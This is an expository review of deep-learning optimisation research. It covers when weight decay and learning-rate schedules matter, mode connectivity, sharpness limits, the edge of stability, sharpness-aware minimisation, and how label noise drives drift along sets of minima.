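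At 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion parameters, the early window of weight decay lowered the final loss and the late window raised it. In one set of runs with the smallest model, the final loss changed by −0.018 when the window started at 0% of training, −0.024 at 20% and +0.006 at 60%. Of these three starting points, 20% was therefore the best and 60% was too late. The table gives final validation losses for windows that cover the first 10% of training. "Best constant" is the best result among the constant weight-decay strengths that the researchers tried.

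| Parameters | No weight decay | Best constant | First 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 million | 3.3860 | 3.3768 | 3.3710 |
| 405 million | 3.0537 | 3.0462 | 3.0287 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.6754 | 2.6743 | 2.6506 |
| 3.4 billion | 2.4832 | 2.4843 | 2.4720 |

A late window of weight decay also leaves less time to recover, and recovery can be slow. In one 1.4-billion-parameter run, weight decay was applied for the first 44% of training, and when it ended the loss was 0.26 higher than in the run without it. The loss fell below that of the comparison run only after 73% of training, and finished 0.0275 lower. To account for the difference in recovery time, Arefin and colleagues also compared 405-million-parameter models at equal numbers of steps after the window ended. Early windows still helped and the late one still hurt, although the late run's recovery included the final learning-rate decay,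 which makes the comparison less exact.

Weight decay during the early window helped mostly by making later updates larger relative to the weights. Muon's updates have a roughly fixed size, so they change a network with smaller weights proportionally more, and early weight decay left the weights smaller for the rest of training. To test whether the step sizes mattered, the researchers held the weights of new 162-million-parameter models at a fixed size and copied the relative step sizes from the earlier runs. This reproduced the benefit. Copying only the step sizes from after the window gave 0.018 of the 0.022 improvement.

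Most of these results come from single seeds, though the main comparison at 162 million parameters used five. With AdamW, early weight decay helped at 162 million parameters but not at 405 million. The main runs used less than one pass through the data, so the lower loss reflects how much the models learned rather than a choice between equally good solutions.

Even weight decay does not always work best when applied early. Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, trained a tiny transformer to apply two memorised rules in sequence and tested it on pairs of rules it had not seen together. Weight decay during the first quarter of training left accuracy at about 0.15, which Ali counts as chance, while the same amount in the middle of training gave between 0.85 and 0.91. Delaying the start of the first window by 400 of 20,000 steps raised accuracy to 0.93. Strong decay in the opening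 steps may therefore have prevented learning, rather than coming too early to help.

Other work describes when language models learn, but not when their outcome becomes fixed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) discusses Pythia, a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. Most of Pythia's gains on benchmarks come between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and difficult texts do most to move the parameters towards their final values in the middle of training. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that models given the same data in different orders pass through the same phases but spend different amounts of time in each. Neither finding rules out that a model could learn the same things later.

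### A large learning rate at the start

Starting with a large learning rate and lowering it later is standard practice, even though a small rate often looks better at first. *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (Li, Wei and Ma, 2019) compared starting rates of 0.1 and 0.01 for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. The small rate gave better training and test accuracy until the first learning rate cut at epoch 60. Soon afterwards, the network that had started at 0.1 overtook the other on test accuracy and stayed ahead.

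Their explanation is that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns. Suppose a fifth of the training examples contain only pattern A, a fifth only pattern B, and the rest both. Pattern A follows a simple rule but is noisy, so learning it well takes many examples. Pattern B needs a more complicated rule but has only a few forms, so a network can memorise it from few examples.

At a small learning rate, the network memorises pattern B quickly. It then correctly classifies the examples that contain both patterns, so their loss is small and they produce almost no gradient for learning pattern A. The network must learn A from the 20% of examples that contain only A. At a large learning rate, noise in the updates prevents the network from memorising B, so it learns A from the 80% of examples that contain it. It learns B after the rate falls. Li, Wei and Ma proved that this happens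 in a two-layer network on artificial data of this kind.

Another test used real pictures, with a small, easily memorised patch added to 80% of the training set. In some cases the patch replaced the picture. A network that started at a small learning rate learned the patch almost at once, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 70%, compared with about 83% after training on the original data. A network that started at a large rate did not learn the patch until the rate fell. Noise can provide some of the benefit of a large learning rate. On unaltered CIFAR-10, adding noise inside a small-rate network and later reducing the noise raised accuracy by 4.72 percentage points.

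Later studies narrow this result. *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, 2024) found that the best final networks came only from a narrow range of starting rates, just above the highest rate at which training still converges. Training that started at higher rates did not reach a region with good solutions. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, switching from a large rate to a small one at various points. The longer the networks trained at the large rate, the flatter their solutions were and the better they did on new images. This suggests that time at a high rate matters, not just the first few epochs.

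*The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) links the early learning rate to sharpness. In many networks, sharpness rises at the start of training. The break-even point is where it first reaches the stability limit, which is 2/η (where η is the learning rate) when each step uses the full dataset, and lower with small batches. Above that limit, each step overshoots in the steepest direction, and training moves to a less sharp region.

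In a simple image network, the highest sharpness during training was 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 211 with a rate of 0.01. If each step used all the training data, the limits on sharpness would be 20 and 200. On CIFAR-10, sharpness peaked early, at around 60% training accuracy. Jastrzębski and colleagues left the connection between sharpness and performance on new data to future work.

The break-even point comes early in training, but the limit still applies afterwards, as it did when Zhou and colleagues switched from SAM to gradient descent. An early learning rate therefore does not determine the final sharpness if a later phase is long enough to change it.

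### Copies of one run that end in the same valley

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested when in training a network's final valley is determined. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with a different random data order and augmentation. They counted the two trained copies as in the same valley if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points along the straight line between their weights.

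When the copies split at the first step, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing for all but the smallest network. On CIFAR-10, the copies ended in one valley if they split after 3% of training for a ResNet-20 and 1.5% for a VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they had to split later, after 20% of training for a ResNet-50 and 16% for an Inception-v3. These figures use test error. By training error, the ResNet-50 had to train longer before the split, and the Inception-v3 copies did not end in one valley at any split point tested.

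Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 copies for a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate reset to its starting value, and got almost identical results. This is strong evidence that after early training, the random order of the data no longer affects which valley these networks end up in. Both copies always used the same optimiser, so the experiment does not show whether changing the optimiser late in training could move a network to another valley.

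In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all randomness after the split and instead changed one copy's weights slightly. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different valleys. Later, a change that small no longer separated them, but larger changes still could. A network's commitment to a valley is therefore a matter of degree, and whether it holds depends on the size of the change. Pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, though with some language models, more pretraining made later fine-tuning less stable.

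Training also continues to narrow the choice of region after the valley is fixed. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied paths of low loss between separately trained image networks. The loss hardly rose along these paths, but the curvature increased. Gradient noise pushes a network away from high curvature, so networks trained with SGD while confined to such a path drifted back towards one end. When two networks shared the first part of their training, a curvature barrier remained between them even at some split points late enough for the loss barrier to have disappeared. Two networks can therefore be in the same valley, as judged by loss, and still be unlikely to move to each other's position.

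### Does early training pick the valley and late training the point?

Early training may determine which valley the network ends in, and late training may determine where in that valley it ends. This would resolve the apparent contradiction between late SAM and the results on early training. The splitting experiments support the first part. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also supports it, since copies from one run shared the strongest directions in their weight matrices when they ended in the same valley. Copies from different runs shared neither the directions nor a valley, even with the same data order after the split. Late SAM supports the second part because it improved the network without leaving SGD's valley.

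Late weight decay is harder to explain. In the experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, it moved the weights without improving test accuracy. In their two-dimensional plot of the training paths, networks that stopped using weight decay at epoch 25 or 50 ended in different regions, while those that stopped between epochs 75 and 200 ended at different points in one region. This fits the account, except that the networks in the shared region were about equally accurate. The plot also cannot show whether a loss barrier separates two regions.

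Late SAM and late weight decay may move a network in different directions, only one of which affects test accuracy. In these networks, weight decay raised the trace of the Fisher information, a standard approximation to the Hessian, so it was not acting as a weaker form of SAM. The small amount of late weight decay may also explain part of the result. Either explanation would reconcile the result with the account that late training picks the point, but we could no longer infer from that account whether the choice matters.

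The language-model results fit less well, because the early effect does not seem to depend on which valley the network enters. When Arefin and colleagues reset the size of the weights at the end of the early window, most of the benefit of weight decay disappeared. Early weight decay had helped mainly by leaving smaller weights, and therefore larger relative steps, for the rest of training. In principle, adjusting the step size later could have a similar effect. Weight decay in the late window shrank the weights by the same factor but did not have this effect, and the researchers do not know why.

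Pawlak's recovery experiment also limits the account. If early blur had trapped a network in a bad valley for good, resetting the learning rate should not have helped so much. Either the network left the valley, or the valley contained good solutions that the network could not reach with small steps. Measuring the loss along the line between the networks before and after recovery would help to distinguish these two possibilities. In both cases, early training decided the outcome only because the learning rate was low afterwards, as it usually is when researchers test a late change of optimiser.

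## Theory: why optimisers leave sharp minima

The learning rate had such a strong effect in these experiments partly because it limits how sharp a minimum the optimiser can stay in. The limit also depends on the optimiser, so SAM may be unable to stay in a minimum where SGD had settled.

### The limit for gradient descent

Close to a minimum, the loss along one direction is about ½ax², where x is the distance from the minimum and a is the curvature. The slope is ax, so a step of gradient descent gives

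x ← x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

On the loss ax²/2, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa. If ηa is below 1, x shrinks steadily towards the minimum at 0. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. If ηa is above 2, each step overshoots and lands further away. Gradient descent therefore converges only if a < 2/η. With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the largest eigenvalue must stay below 2/η. A minimum that meets this condition is linearly stable, which means that, under a linear approximation of the model, gradient descent started close to it does not move away.

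In the two-parameter model with loss ½(uv − 1)², the minimum at (4, ¼) has sharpness 16.1 and the one at (3, ⅓) has sharpness 9.1. With a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent is stable only at minima with sharpness below 10. Each step near (4, ¼) multiplies the displacement from the minimum by about −2.2, so gradient descent leaves, but it stays near (3, ⅓), where the factor is −0.82. With a learning rate of 0.05, the sharpness limit is 40 and both minima are stable.

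Linear stability does not predict where the parameters go after leaving a sharp minimum, but in this model their path is easy to calculate. Starting from (4, 0.26) at a learning rate of 0.2, the loss climbs from 0.0008 to nearly 17 in seven steps. The eighth step lands at (0.64, 1.33), and the run then converges near (0.73, 1.38), where the sharpness is only 2.4. The sharpness falls because each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². With tiny steps this factor is almost exactly 1, so u² − v² barely changes. Large overshoots shrink the difference between u² and v², and on the curve of minima a smaller difference means lower sharpness.

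The run ended with sharpness far below the limit of 10. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that such gaps are common in matrix factorisation, of which the uv model is the simplest case. Deep networks trained with gradient descent tend instead to end with sharpness just below 2/η, because something keeps pushing it up.

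### How batch noise tightens the limit

SGD has to satisfy the same limit as gradient descent, and its gradient noise adds a further one. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, proved that a minimum with zero training loss can be linearly stable for SGD only if

‖H‖_F² ≤ B / (η²γ).

Here ‖H‖_F is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian at the minimum, B is the batch size, and γ measures how closely the gradient noise aligns with the curvature. The result assumes squared loss.

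Under squared loss, an example's gradient is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output, so the noise shrinks as the errors do and is strongest in the directions that change the outputs most. Near a zero-loss minimum, those are the directions of highest curvature. If the sizes of the errors were unrelated to the output gradients, the noise covariance Σ for a single example would be about 2LH, where L is the loss and H its Hessian. Wu and colleagues need only the weaker condition tr(ΣH) ≥ 2γL‖H‖_F², in which γ would be 1 if Σ were 2LH. They proved this alignment between noise and curvature for some simple models and measured it in others. In a small convolutional network, the measured γ stayed between about 1.0 and 1.05 while the number of parameters grew more than a hundredfold.

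The bound follows from how much the noise raises the loss. In one step, the noise raises the expected loss by ½η²tr(HΣ)/B, which is at least η²γ‖H‖_F²/B times the current loss. If that multiple is greater than 1, the expected loss grows exponentially, because the noise grows with the loss. Noise of a fixed size would raise the loss at most linearly.

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained networks with gradient descent until they had nearly converged to a minimum, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. That minimum was stable for gradient descent, so only batch noise could drive the network out. In their small models, SGD reached a region of high loss within ten steps. Larger image networks also escaped exponentially fast.

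At ordinary batch sizes, the bound limits the number of sharp directions more than the sharpness of any one of them. With B = 128 and γ = 1, it allows a Frobenius norm of 11.3/η, while the limit on the largest eigenvalue is still 2/η. Up to 32 eigenvalues could therefore equal 2/η without violating the noise bound, whereas gradient descent alone would allow any number.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact stability threshold for the expected squared distance from the minimum, again at zero-loss minima. The threshold is the same as for a procedure that usually takes a full-dataset step but, with probability about 1/B, takes a step on a single example. With moderate batches, SGD's sharpness limit is therefore often close to 2/η. The difference is larger when the curvature varies strongly between examples. Wu and colleagues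 ignored the contribution of the full gradient, so their bound is most accurate for small batches.

Instability also does not guarantee that SGD moves somewhere flatter. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a loss on which SGD ends in the sharper of two minima even when it starts in the flatter one. Whether SGD favours flat minima therefore depends on the shape of the loss and the noise.

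### Why jumps over a barrier are different

SGD can also leave a stable minimum if a chance series of batches carries it over the surrounding barrier. This is much slower than escape by instability. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, adapted a formula from physics for the average waiting time, which is proportional to

exp[(2BΔL/η)(s/h₁ + (1 − s)/h₂)].

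ΔL is the height of the barrier, h₁ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape path, h₂ is the size of the (negative) curvature at the top, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The optimiser escapes sooner from a sharper minimum. The learning rate is in the denominator of the exponent, so lowering the rate tenfold makes the exponent ten times larger. An exponential factor of e⁵, or about 150, would become e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

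The formula assumes that the noise is weak, that the loss is roughly quadratic around the minimum and the top of the barrier, and that the parameters have settled into a steady spread around the minimum before they escape. It also takes the noise covariance to be H/B, whatever the loss. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, dropped that last assumption, because under squared loss the noise shrinks with the loss. In their result, the waiting time depends on the ratio of the loss at the top to the loss at the minimum, raised to the power

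B/(ηh₁) + 1 − n/2,

where n is the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. At a minimum with exactly zero loss there is no noise, and the wait is infinite.

Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a small classifier of handwritten digits, using batches of 10. They measured how long the loss took to reach a threshold, because this is easier to detect than crossing a barrier. The results matched the formula with h₁ = 95.6 and n = 9, but n was hard to measure, so they chose the value that fitted. With these values, the formula's factor in the time to reach twice the minimum's loss is about 120 at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 10³⁰ at 0.001.

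Under both formulas, jumps over a substantial barrier are very unlikely once the learning rate is low. This fits the finding by Frankle and colleagues that copies of a network end in the same valley if they split late enough. It also means that late SAM probably does not work by crossing barriers. Instability needs only a small displacement from the minimum, which a network in training always has, whereas crossing a barrier needs a lucky series of batches.

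### Four claims about switching to SAM

Zhou and colleagues use instability to explain why a few epochs of SAM change a network so much. They claim that SAM leaves the minimum that SGD found exponentially fast, stays in the same valley, ends at a flatter minimum and converges quickly once there. Each claim has its own theorem, and the theorems rest on different assumptions.

All four theorems use a simplified SAM,

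θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)),

in which the uphill step is the gradient multiplied by a constant. Ordinary SAM always moves a distance ρ uphill, whereas the simplified step shrinks near a minimum. The stochastic version also draws separate batches for the two gradients.

On a one-dimensional quadratic, the slope at the uphill point is a(1 + ρa)x, so the stability condition becomes a(1 + ρa) < 2/η. In the uv model with a learning rate of 0.2, setting ρ to 0.02 lowers the limit on sharpness from 10 to 8.5. Simplified SAM therefore leaves the minimum at (3, ⅓), although gradient descent stays there.

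With batch noise, the corresponding bound for simplified SAM is

‖H‖_F²(1 + ρ²γ‖H‖_F²/B) ≤ B/(η²γ).

This result supports the claims of exponential escape and a flatter end point. It assumes squared loss, aligned noise and a network close enough to a zero-loss minimum for the linear approximation to hold. It also depends on how close SGD had come to its own bound, because a much flatter minimum could be stable for SAM too. The evidence on this point is empirical. Zhou and colleagues rely on measurements by Wu and colleagues, who found SGD near its bound in several networks.

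The two bounds show how much stricter SAM is. Let q be the largest squared Frobenius norm that SAM allows, as a share of the largest that SGD allows. Substituting this into the SAM bound cancels B and γ and leaves

q + (ρ/η)²q² = 1.

The share therefore depends only on ρ/η. With ρ = 0.05, it is 0.83 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.18 at 0.01. For the norm itself, SAM's limit is 9% below SGD's at the higher rate and 57% below at the lower one. These figures are calculated for the simplified SAM. Ordinary SAM with a radius of 0.05 may not match them, because its uphill step does not shrink with the gradient and so may have a stronger effect near a minimum.

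The theorem that SAM stays in the valley covers a single parameter trained on the full dataset. It assumes that the valley is sub-quadratic, meaning that its curvature is highest at the bottom and falls towards the sides. SAM is then unstable at the bottom but meets lower curvature as it moves out. The theorem also requires a learning rate η that is small relative to the valley's width, and ρ no larger than η.

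*Rod Flow* (2026) gives a simple example of such a valley, with loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, where S is the curvature at the bottom and Q sets how fast the curvature falls away from the bottom. If S is slightly above 2/η, gradient descent alternates between the two points where w² = (S − 2/η)/Q, and the slope divided by w is exactly 2/η at both. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) proves more generally that gradient descent with a large learning rate does not diverge when the loss grows more slowly than a quadratic. For real networks, the evidence that SAM stays in the valley is still that Zhou and colleagues found no barrier in their measurements.

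The theorem on fast convergence shows that the expected loss falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step. It assumes that the noise shrinks with the loss, that the slope is never small while the loss is high, and that the sharpness is at most M everywhere. The learning rate η must be at most 1/(2M), so the sharpness can't exceed 1/(2η) at any point, which is a quarter of the limit for gradient descent. The theorem's other conditions imply that ρ is at most η/24, and at that value SAM's limit on the squared norm is only 0.2% below SGD's.

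These conditions cannot hold around a minimum that SAM escapes, because SAM would then converge there. The convergence theorem can therefore apply only to the flatter region that SAM reaches afterwards. The four theorems explain separate parts of the path under different conditions, and together they do not prove that SAM follows all of it.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The theory of late SAM assumes that SGD has reached a minimum about as sharp as it can be without making SGD unstable. There is strong evidence that this usually happens for gradient descent on the full dataset. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports that sharpness tends to keep rising while it is below 2/η, which the paper calls progressive sharpening. When sharpness reaches 2/η, it stops rising and hovers there, and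 the loss goes up and down from step to step while still falling over longer periods. This regime is called the edge of stability.

The sharpness of a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with almost infinitely small steps grew from about 6 to 2,228. Staying below the limit for the whole run would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. Any practical learning rate therefore brought this network's sharpness to the limit.

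In another run, they lowered the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.0067 after 6,000 steps, which raised the limit from 200 to 300. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped at the new limit. Training had tended to increase sharpness all along, but the higher learning rate had limited it. The same tendency explains why sharpness rose to 200 when Zhou and colleagues switched a network from full-batch SAM to gradient descent.

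Nobody has fully explained progressive sharpening. It is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability* (2022) found it in much simpler models too. With cross-entropy loss, however, sharpness usually drops at the end of training, because the loss becomes less curved as the network grows more confident in its correct answers.

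In full-batch training, the standard form of momentum raises the limit to (2 + 2β)/η, where β is the share of the previous step carried into the next one. At the common value of β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η, so turning momentum off late in training could make a previously stable minimum unstable. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that when training uses batches, the size of momentum's effect also depends on the batch size.

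### How oscillation brings sharpness down

A quadratic loss predicts that gradient descent diverges once sharpness passes 2/η. Damian and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why real networks usually avoid this by including the next term in the approximation. Suppose that the parameters have moved a distance x from a central point along the sharpest direction e. With S for the sharpness, the gradient there is approximately

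∇L + xSe + ½x²∇S.

The middle term produces the oscillation. It changes sign whenever x does, so it roughly cancels over two steps. The last term depends on x², so it never cancels. Because the optimiser moves against the gradient, this term pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and the push grows with the square of the oscillation's amplitude.

The result is a repeating cycle. Sharpness rises past 2/η, and the oscillation grows until it drives sharpness back below that limit. The oscillation then dies down and sharpness starts to rise again. In the uv model, sharpness falls in a similar way, but nothing pushes it back up once the parameters reach the curve of minima, so the cycle does not repeat.

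Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent at the edge of stability closely follows a path on which the sharpness may not exceed 2/η. The proof assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit, and that the shape of the loss meets further conditions. In practice, several eigenvalues are often at the limit together, and the oscillations along their directions affect one another.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handle this case by averaging over the oscillations instead of following each one. The averaged path is a smooth curve called the central flow. When one eigenvalue is at the limit, the flow is

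dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average of x². Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at exactly 2/η, so the theory can calculate it:

σ² = 2α/β, with α = −∇L·∇S and β = ‖∇S‖².

Here α is the strength of progressive sharpening, and β determines how strongly the oscillation counteracts it. Substituting σ² into the flow removes the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. Gradient descent at the edge therefore continues to lower the loss, but only by moving in directions that leave the sharpness unchanged.

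The derivation is informal, but its predictions are accurate. In an image transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, the central flow stayed close to the parameters' actual path and correctly predicted the size of the oscillations, while a flow without the sharpness term drifted steadily away. According to the theory, RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, drifts towards regions where it can take larger steps. This is a reason to expect that switching to an adaptive optimiser changes which regions training tends to reach, as well as how fast it moves through them. The theory covers only full-batch training.

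### The edge of stability with small batches

With small batches, the ordinary sharpness usually settles below 2/η, and further below it as batches get smaller. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extended the self-stabilisation argument to explain the gap. Progressive sharpening and oscillation still balance when the average of x² is 2α/β. But noise now adds η²σ_u² to x² at each step, where σ_u² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. To keep the average steady, the oscillation must shrink by the same amount between additions, and it shrinks only when sharpness is below 2/η. Solving for the balance gives

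S ≈ 2/η − ηβσ_u²/(4α).

Smaller batches raise σ_u², which widens the gap. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched measurements on several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10. Their proof, like the earlier one, assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit.

Batch sharpness does reach 2/η in small-batch training. It is the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. It is more informative than ordinary sharpness here because each batch has a slightly different loss surface, and SGD has to remain stable on the mixture of these surfaces. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) also warns that a loss that goes up and down does not by itself show that training has reached the edge, since batch noise can also cause this.

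### What changes when the learning rate falls

Lowering the learning rate loosens all of these limits. The table shows the effect of cutting it tenfold with everything else fixed. The SAM figure is for the simplified version with ρ = 0.05 and a learning rate cut from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Quantity | Formula | Effect of a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue allowed by gradient descent | 2/η | 10 times higher |
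| Squared Frobenius norm allowed by SGD | B/(η²γ) | 100 times higher |
| Squared Frobenius norm allowed by simplified SAM | q × B/(η²γ) | 22 times higher |
| Batch sharpness at the edge of stability | 2/η | 10 times higher |
| Waiting time to cross a barrier | exponential in B/η | main exponent 10 times larger |

A minimum that is stable before the learning rate is cut is still stable afterwards, so learning-rate decay cannot push a network out of a minimum as a stricter optimiser can. Decay raises the limit on sharpness, and progressive sharpening can then move the network towards sharper regions. How far it moves depends on how many steps remain and how strong the sharpening pressure is. With cross-entropy loss, the drop in sharpness at the end of training may counteract this movement.

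This suggests why the timing of a switch to SAM could matter. At a learning rate of 0.01, simplified SAM allows a squared Frobenius norm 18 times as high as SGD allows at 0.1. If SGD has been at its limit at 0.1 and the rate then drops to 0.01, SAM could not drive the network out of its minimum until the network became sharper. In the WideResNet experiments by Zhou and colleagues, SGD had 55 epochs to make the network sharper. Starting SAM at different times after a cut, while measuring sharpness, would test this explanation.

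The theory also predicts that switching from SGD to SAM acts faster than switching from SAM to SGD. A switch to SAM can make the current minimum unstable, and the network then leaves it exponentially fast. In the full-batch case, any minimum that is stable for simplified SAM is also stable for gradient descent, so the reverse switch does not force the network out. The network can still lose the flatness it gained from SAM, but only through progressive sharpening, which takes time and requires some remaining slope in the loss. This is consistent with the suggestion that a very low learning rate preserved SAM's benefit in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs.

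The edge-of-stability argument applies more readily to large language models than the results for zero-loss minima do, because it depends on the curvature at the network's current position and does not require the network to have reached a minimum. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw the same rise in sharpness to 2/η in a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text. They used the full dataset at every step and a constant learning rate, so whether sharpness also rises during the decay phase of a large model has to be measured directly.

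## Theory: slow movement among solutions of equal loss

Even after a network reaches a stable minimum, gradient noise can move it slowly along the set of minima. Some kinds of noise move it steadily towards flatter solutions.

### How noise with zero mean causes a drift

A simple valley shows the mechanism. Let the loss be

L(x, y) = ½a(y)x²,

where x is the distance from the valley floor, y is the position along the floor, and a(y) is the curvature across the valley at that position. Every point on the floor (x = 0) has zero loss. The slope along the valley is ½a′(y)x², where a′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. On the floor this slope is zero. On either side of the floor, the loss rises towards the sharper end of the valley, so gradient descent moves towards the flatter end.

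Gradient noise keeps pushing x from one side of the valley to the other. The slope along the valley depends on x², so the effects of pushes to either side add up instead of cancelling. This slope comes from the third derivative of the loss, which measures how the curvature changes. The self-stabilisation argument uses the same mechanism, except that here noise, rather than instability, causes the oscillation.

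Most of the theory uses label noise, which means adding a fresh random error to the target at every step. Let c be the variance of these errors. With squared loss and one example per batch, the gradient noise across the valley has variance ca. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηa and adds noise with variance η²ca, and these two effects balance when

average of x² = ηc/(2 − ηa) ≈ ηc/2.

At small learning rates the curvature cancels out, because a steeper valley has more noise but also a stronger pull back to the floor. The average movement along the valley is therefore −¼η²c·a′(y) per step.

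In a network with many steep directions, the jitter is equally large in all of them, so the drift lowers the sum of their curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian. Label noise acts only in directions that change the network's outputs on the training examples, so it does not directly push the parameters along the set of minima.

### From the first steps to the whole path

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that this drift occurs in smooth networks of any shape under squared loss and label noise. Wherever the trace has a slope along the set of minima, SGD moves a distance of order η^0.4 in about η^−1.6 steps. At a learning rate η of 0.01, that is about 0.16 in 1,600 steps, ignoring constants. The distance shrinks to zero with the learning rate, so the theorem shows which way SGD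 starts to drift but not where it ends up.

Their experiments ran for longer. In one, they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random measurements. Training error soon reached zero with or without label noise. Test error then fell to zero only with label noise, over a time proportional to 1/η².

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, joined many short stretches of this kind into one path. They proved that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B, σ² is the variance of the label errors and B is the batch size. The penalty R adds up one term for each eigenvalue a of the Hessian:

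−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηa/2).

For small learning rates, each eigenvalue a contributes about a/4 to R, so R is about a quarter of the trace. Eigenvalues close to the stability limit of 2/η count for more. The pull on an eigenvalue is twice its small-rate value at a = 1/η and ten times that value at a = 1.8/η. A high learning rate therefore favours solutions whose largest eigenvalue is small, while a low learning rate favours solutions with a small trace. Lowering the rate can change which solutions SGD moves towards, as well as how fast it reaches them.

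Damian and colleagues also tested whether label noise could improve solutions that generalise poorly. They started a ResNet-18 from two parameter settings that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but had test accuracies of only 76% and 48%. They then trained it with SGD while randomly changing 20% of the labels. From the first setting, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and from the second it came within 1 percentage point. The trace fell as accuracy rose. So, given enough noise and time, training can repair even a very poor solution after the network has fitted its data. But these were long runs (the researchers smoothed one plot with a 100-epoch average), so they do not show that a short final phase would be enough.

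The analysis by Li and colleagues in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* follows the whole path for about η^−2 steps and allows any kind of gradient noise. Its main idea is to track the minimum that gradient descent with tiny steps would reach from the current parameters. Ordinary descent towards the valley floor does not change that minimum, so only the slow movement remains. With label noise, this movement follows

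dY/dt = −(c/4) P(Y) ∇tr H(Y), with t = kη²,

where Y is the position on the set of minima, H is the Hessian, k is the number of steps, and P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the set. In words, the parameters slide along the set in the direction that lowers the trace fastest, and one unit of time takes 1/η² steps.

Other kinds of noise have different effects. Noise along the set of solutions produces a random walk, and noise across it produces a drift that does not always lower the trace. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the drift lowers the product of the non-zero eigenvalues instead. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD with ordinary batch noise cycles forever, so there is not always a measure of sharpness that keeps falling.

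### The drift in the two-parameter model

In the uv model, suppose the target is randomly 0 or 2 at each step, instead of always 1. The average target is still 1, so the minima still form the curve uv = 1. Each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r², where r is the error on the noisy target. Near the curve, r² averages about 1, so u² − v² shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/η² steps.

The table follows the limiting equation from (3, ⅓) at a learning rate of 0.01. An actual run would jitter around these positions.

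| Steps | u | v | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.33 | 9.11 |
| 10,000 | 1.88 | 0.53 | 3.83 |
| 20,000 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 50,000 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

Gradient descent without noise would stay at (3, ⅓). *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves more generally that when one group of weights can grow as another shrinks without changing the loss, SGD moves them towards a point where the gradient noise in the two groups is balanced. Adding external noise to gradient descent instead makes the weights wander ever further along the set of solutions with equal loss.

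### How many steps the drift takes

A noticeable drift takes about 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, 10,000 steps at 0.01 and a million at 0.001. These figures leave out constants that depend on the noise and the shape of the loss. In the uv model, for instance, halving the size of the label errors makes the drift four times slower.

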